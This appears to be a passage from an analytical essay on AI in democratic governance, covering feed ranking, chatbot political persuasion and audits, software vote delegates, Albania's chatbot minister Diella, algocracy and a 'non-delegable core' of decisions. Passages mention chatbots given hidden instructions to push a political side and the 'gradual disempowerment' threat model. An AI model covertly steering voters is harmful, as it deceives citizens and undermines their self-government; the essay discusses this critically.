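Feeds have partly replaced editors, too. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the newest-first feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, but 11.3% of the feeds ranked by X's algorithm. The algorithm shows users less of what editors produce, which counts against defending it by appeal to the tradition of editing.

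### What each remedy leaves to the citizen

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. This gives citizens a real choice, but the evidence suggests the option changes little for people who have already used the algorithm. Most people also keep the default, and 76% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X were using the algorithmic feed at the start. A newest-first feed has its own bias, toward accounts that post often. If someone follows ten accounts, and nine post once a day while the tenth posts 21 times, the tenth supplies 70% of the feed.

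Another proposal would let people choose who ranks their feed. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford have called for "middleware", software from independent companies that would sit between a platform and its users. A user might pick a ranking from a newspaper, a church or a university. Piccardi and colleagues have shown that outsiders can rerank a feed with a delay of about three seconds when it first opens, and they found no significant drop in the time people spent on X. But their extension worked only in desktop browsers, and it sent people's feeds to the researchers' server. Many users wouldn't want to send theirs to a company.

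Middleware leaves more to the citizen than a single alternative feed does, because it lets people choose what the ranking is for. Someone who enjoys hostile posts could pick a provider that supplies more of them, and people could end up hearing only from their own side, as Sunstein worries. Still, letting people choose seems better than letting X or the government decide for everyone which posts are too hostile. The eight features the language model looked for are reasonable, but people disagree about whether a particular post is an attack on democracy or a justified warning about one.

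Disclosure leaves the whole decision to the citizen, but its value depends on what a company has to disclose. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. This isn't very surprising, because knowing that a machine wrote an argument doesn't tell anyone whether the argument is good. It would be more useful to know which side the chatbot was set up to support. Velez and colleagues cite research in which chatbots persuaded people less if they seemed politically biased. A campaign's chatbot should therefore have to disclose which campaign it represents, as a canvasser would.

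A company won't disclose an instruction it has hidden, so somebody else has to look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. The Dutch authority's test with 1,500 invented voters shows how this can work even when answers vary from person to person. Bagchi and colleagues want similar audits of feeds. They also want platforms to be required to announce major changes, since the public still doesn't know exactly when most of Meta's 63 changes took effect. Auditors would have to publish their results in time for voters to use them. The Dutch authority published its warning eight days before the election.

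## Could machines vote or govern on people's behalf?

A chatbot that recommends a party still leaves the voter to mark the ballot, but other proposals would give software a larger role in self-government. The most modest would have it help citizens write down what they agree on. A bolder one would have it vote on their behalf, and the boldest would let it run parts of the state.

### Drafting a statement people can accept

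Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the modest version in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher whose account of public debate Elster discussed. People in Britain, in groups of about five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to choose what to show the group. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement.

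The studies had 5,734 participants in total. They preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and discussion often brought their views closer together. The mediators were not professionals, so a skilled one might have done better. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a mistake. As Elster warned, agreement isn't always a good sign.

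Still, the members form the opinions, criticise the drafts and decide whether to accept the result. The system's power lies in choosing which drafts they see. A group could limit that power by writing a rival draft.

### A delegate for every citizen

In a 2018 talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and societies, proposed giving each citizen a software delegate that would vote on bills as they would. He thinks direct democracy fails mainly because nobody has time to study every bill. The delegate would learn a citizen's views from data they gave it. People could choose among competing delegates and correct one that misjudged their views.

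Someone who agrees with one party about taxes and another about schools has to accept a bundle of policies at every election. A machine delegate is attractive because it could vote on each question separately. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could do this with policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's choices better than a rule which assumed that everyone supports whatever their own side proposes.

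A delegate that predicts people's votes better than party labels do may still be too inaccurate to vote for them. Suppose 520 of 1,000 citizens support a bill and 480 oppose it, and their delegates predict 75% of the votes correctly. Whether the bill passes depends on how the errors are divided between supporters and opponents.

| | Citizens | "Yes" votes if delegates are right 75% of the time on both sides | "Yes" votes if they are right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents |
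|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 520 | 390 | 364 |
| Opponents | 480 | 120 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 510 | 460 |

When the delegates are equally accurate about both sides, the majority shrinks from 52% to 51%, but the bill still passes. This always holds if they do better than chance. For true support s and accuracy a, predicted support differs from one half by

(s − 1/2) × (2a − 1),

which here is 0.02 × 0.5, or one percentage point. When the delegates understand opponents better than supporters, predicted support falls to 46% and the bill fails, although overall accuracy has hardly changed (74.8%). A much smaller imbalance would be enough. If the delegates were right about 74% of supporters and 76% of opponents, the vote would be a tie.

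Such imbalances are likely. Supporters might be younger or poorer and have left fewer records of their opinions, or they might have changed their minds recently. An official who knew both accuracy rates could correct the total:

(0.46 − 0.20) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.52.

But to learn those rates, the official would have to run an opinion poll, asking a random sample of citizens how they really wanted to vote. The correction would also fix only the total, and about 250 of the 1,000 citizens would still have a delegate that voted against their wishes.

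Hidalgo could fairly reply that low turnout distorts elections just as bad predictions do. If 50% of supporters and 60% of opponents turn out, the bill loses by 288 votes to 260. Low turnout also tends to leave out the young and the poor. But people who stay home know they haven't voted, while a person whose delegate voted the wrong way may not know that anything went wrong.

### Albania's software minister

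In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of the cabinet. Diella would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of everything from roads to computers, and Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A week later, DW reported, Diella's avatar told parliament from a screen, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Legally, Rama himself held direct responsibility for the chatbot.

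Diella seems to have governed very little since. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Diella was technically still a chatbot, and that an IT expert saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. In August, Rama still planned for it to help evaluate tenders "eventually", and the government hadn't fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In September, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

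The government has described two different roles for AI in procurement. In Paris in November 2026, Rama said the aim was procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje*. But when he presented a new centralized purchasing system that month, he said that technology would support every step while humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", will soon join Diella in procurement.

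Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that none of the accused had been indicted by August and that Diella's development wasn't part of the suspect tenders.

The allegations remain unproven, but they point to a weakness in the plan. Software can't take a bribe, but people still write the tender, supply the data and maintain the program. An official who wants a friend's company to win can require ten years' experience with a product that only that company sells. A program that scores every bid correctly will then pick that company. To prevent this, somebody outside the agency must be able to inspect the requirements as well as the scores.

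### If every prediction were right

If each of Hidalgo's delegates voted exactly as its owner would have, the result would match that of a referendum in which everyone took part. Several arguments for democracy give reason to think that something would still be missing.

One objection concerns equal authority. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it lets people live under common rules without some of them being subordinate to others. Perfect software delegates would give everybody one vote, but whoever could rewrite the software could change millions of votes. Even if an honest company never did so, citizens would depend on its honesty, much as subjects depend on a kind king. Open code and many competing suppliers would weaken this objection but not remove it, because most people couldn't inspect the code themselves.

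Another argument is that predicting consent is different from obtaining it. Even if an algorithm predicts perfectly that someone would sell their house for $300,000, the house isn't sold until the owner agrees, and the owner may refuse for any reason. Similarly, a citizen hasn't authorized a vote just because an algorithm predicts that they would. This is a strong objection to a government that gives everyone a delegate by default. It is weaker when a citizen chooses a delegate, knows how it works and can switch it off, because that citizen has actually authorized something.

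People may still be unclear about how much they have authorized. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing because she says she agreed to appear as an assistant on a government website, not as a minister. The government rejects her claim. Citizens could have a similar complaint if they activated a software delegate to vote on parking rules and later found that it had voted to amend the constitution.

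In *Should We Automate Democracy?*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects, as Elster did, to treating democracy as a way of collecting preferences that citizens already have, because people also form their political views by debating with each other. This is the argument that applies most directly to perfect prediction, since a delegate that correctly predicts how someone would vote today still skips the debate that might have changed their mind.

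A better delegate might predict how its owner would vote *after* a debate. But the outcome of a debate depends on who speaks and which arguments occur to them, and if everyone has delegated, nobody has a reason to hold a debate. The delegates would also run out of new evidence about people's views. Software that had learned those views before 2020 would have known very little about whether people supported closing schools in a pandemic, because most hadn't considered it. Citizens worked out their opinions by arguing, often badly, as events unfolded.

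Hidalgo's delegates work most smoothly when people don't take part. The Habermas Machine is less ambitious but does better here, because it needs people to write down what they think and respond to each other's concerns.

### Rule by algorithms nobody can follow

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, extends the worry from voting to government in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" means rule by algorithms. He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund had examined, about whether experts should rule:

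1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Algorithms will be better than people at finding the good ones.
3. Whoever is better at finding good decisions should have the authority to make them.
4. Algorithms should therefore rule.

Estlund rejects the third step, because being right about what to do doesn't give someone the right to rule. Patients are free to ignore a good doctor's advice, and citizens can reasonably refuse to obey experts whose superiority they dispute. Danaher thinks algorithms make the problem worse, since people may be unable to follow how the algorithms reach decisions. A citizen who can't understand a decision can't usefully object to it or help improve it.

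Danaher considers two responses. People could refuse to let algorithms make public decisions, but would then lose whatever algorithms do better. Or they could try to keep up, for example by having humans review decisions or by using technology to improve their own understanding. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

He may ask too much of individual citizens. Hardly anyone understands a whole tax code, and people rely on accountants, journalists and opposition parties to find its faults. Algorithms could meet the same standard if independent experts could examine them and explain their faults in public. But the government would have to give its critics access, and those critics would have to be able to understand what they see.

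### The case for an automated state

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) gives the most confident reply to all this, arguing that automation could make American government both more expert and more democratic. The current system can be inconsistent. In a 2011 study the paper cites, the fifteen most active judges in a single office granted anywhere from under 10% to over 90% of disability claims, and voters had chosen neither policy.

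Congress sets an agency's goals, but thousands of officials carry them out, and some will be lazy, biased or corrupt. Coglianese points out that a program pursues the objective its designers gave it and has no interests of its own. Its designers must also state that objective mathematically, which could push legislators to write clearer laws.

He doesn't think secrecy about a program's details has to be a problem. An official who fines a food company for storing meat at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could likewise disclose what its program is for and show by testing that it does the job at least as well as officials did.

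The comparison works when everyone agrees what the instrument should measure, as they do with temperature, but people disagree about what counts as being too disabled to work. Suppose a program estimates each claimant's chance of qualifying. Testing can't show whether the agency should pay everyone above 50% or only those above 80%, because that depends, as with bail, on which mistakes are worse. Coglianese says the designers must answer to the public. His argument implies that legislators should set the threshold openly, and his case for accountability depends on their doing so.

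Coglianese worries more that automated government could be cold. Like Huq, he rejects a right to a human decision, and he suggests a right to human empathy instead. Automation could free officials from paperwork and give them time to listen, which would improve many people's experience of government. But sympathy from an official who can't change anything doesn't help a claimant contest the result, so the right would be worth much more if the official could also reopen the case.

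### The delegates people already have

Citizens have never made most political decisions themselves. They elect representatives, who pass laws they may not have read in full and leave the details to agencies. If self-government allows this, delegating decisions to software can't be wrong merely because it is delegation.

Administrative law makes this arrangement tolerable by setting conditions on how Congress delegates power to these agencies and how they use it. Caputo draws lessons from it about whether AI should help regulate AI, but they apply more widely. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, rather than simply telling it to do what it thinks best, and must be explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Before making a rule, an agency must usually announce it and consider comments from the people it will affect, who often know things the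 agency doesn't.

Caputo also thinks some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may be unsuitable for delegation. For other matters, software could do the research and propose an answer, which an accountable person would accept or reject. The amount of power delegated can also change. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer, because it thought the agencies had too much freedom. A legislature that delegates to software would likewise need to be able to take power back.

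Elected representatives are supposed to use their own judgment, whereas Hidalgo's software delegates are supposed to vote as their owners would. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his effort, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. A member of parliament may hear evidence, change position and then have to defend the change at the next election. A software delegate that did this would not be working as intended. It can copy a citizen's opinion, but it leaves out the part of representation in which people learn from each other and answer for what they decide.

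Software could still help representatives by estimating what their constituents think about each section of a bill. A member with these estimates would know more than one who relied on letters from the angriest constituents. The member would also have a reason to explain any vote that went against those estimates.

### A non-delegable core

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) try to define a "non-delegable core" of decisions that governments may never hand to software, however good it gets. A decision belongs to this core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making each individual decision of this kind, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards isn't enough.

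They leave open whether people judge better than machines. They argue that a program can't bear responsibility for using power over someone, which is also one of the arguments about dignity. The four features support this conclusion to different degrees.

*Fundamental rights* covers a decision to deport a refugee, which may be impossible to put right later. It fits less well when software grants people a right. A program that adds every eligible adult to the electoral register determines who can vote, but requiring an official to approve each entry would only delay people's right to vote. A rule that required human judgment for refusals would protect people better.

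*Coercive power* covers parking fines as well as prison sentences, because the state will eventually take the money by force if a driver doesn't pay. Few people would want an official to deliberate over every fine, so this feature needs a threshold of seriousness. Engin and colleagues leave such details to later work on particular fields.

Irreversible consequences can count in favour of automation. A computer decides when to close the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam because a wrong decision could flood homes, and the Dutch government didn't want to rely on a tired official at night.

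*Moral judgment* is the most convincing of the four, and the others seem to depend on it. One objection to the core is that people write the rules a program follows, so its decisions are already human. Engin and colleagues reply that rules written beforehand are inadequate for decisions in the core. That is true when a court has to decide whether a frightened parent neglected a child, but not for the storm barrier, because engineers can specify the dangerous water level in advance. The core would therefore be easier to defend if it included only decisions that both require moral judgment and have serious consequences for rights, liberty or life.

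It is also unclear why a person must be present to be accountable. Engin and colleagues point out that ministers traditionally answered for every decision made under their authority, including thousands they never saw. A minister could answer for a program's decisions in the same way. Being present does give the person a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm, which matters most when an appeal could not help, as with weapons.

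Their example of what can go wrong is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded money back from people on benefits. It often calculated debts by averaging a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging their $26,000 income over the year made it look as though they had earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government gradually removed human review of the debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

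An employee who looked at the payslips could have seen the mistake. But people had chosen to use averages, so somebody also needed to check whether that method was lawful before the first letter went out.

Engin and colleagues reject two other ways around the core. They argue that having one AI system check another doesn't help, because no person has yet taken responsibility. Software may also be more consistent and easier to inspect than officials, but that improves the decisions without settling who answers for them. They accept that the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it, and the more likely human review is to become a formality. They still want institutions that keep people in charge, but they don't say how many extra mistakes would be too many.

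Engin and colleagues also apply the idea to patterns that no single decision reveals. Removing one post from a social network rarely threatens anybody's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a whole country hears. No official could approve each one, so they ask for continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern. This is sensible, though it is a duty to supervise software that already makes the decisions. The monitor would also need to be independent of the government, since an office that corrects what citizens hear could easily abuse that power.

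### When a state no longer needs its citizens

The arguments so far assume that governments will keep letting citizens decide how much to delegate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) questions that assumption. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army, and because treating them too badly risks strikes, evasion and revolt. If AI did most of this work, the state could manage without its citizens' cooperation. This could happen without any machine seizing power, if ministries and companies each replaced people for ordinary reasons, such as cost, until the public had little bargaining power left.

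Workers lose bargaining power with the state as their share of its revenue shrinks. If taxes on people's work supply 80% of revenue and a quarter of workers strike, the state loses 20% of its income for as long as the strike lasts. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same strike costs the state 2.5%. Engin and colleagues mention a tradition in political history that treats representation as something rulers gave in return for taxes.

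States that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test, because they can also raise money without taxing their people much. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resources to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that a country with strong institutions can become rich without needing its workers and still keep its elections.

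Retired people are another reason for doubt, because their example suggests that a vote can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Most no longer earn wages or serve in the army, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because retired people vote.

But votes have this power only while officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and in Norway people still hold those jobs. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled police and troops, but local leaders and commanders let the marchers pass, and the government fell within weeks. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most worrying where software would replace the people who could refuse to suppress a protest.

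This is a better reason to include coercive power in the non-delegable core than any single parking fine provides. A program might issue each fine, or even make each arrest, more accurately than an officer would, but a government that enforced all its decisions this way would no longer need officers who were willing to obey.
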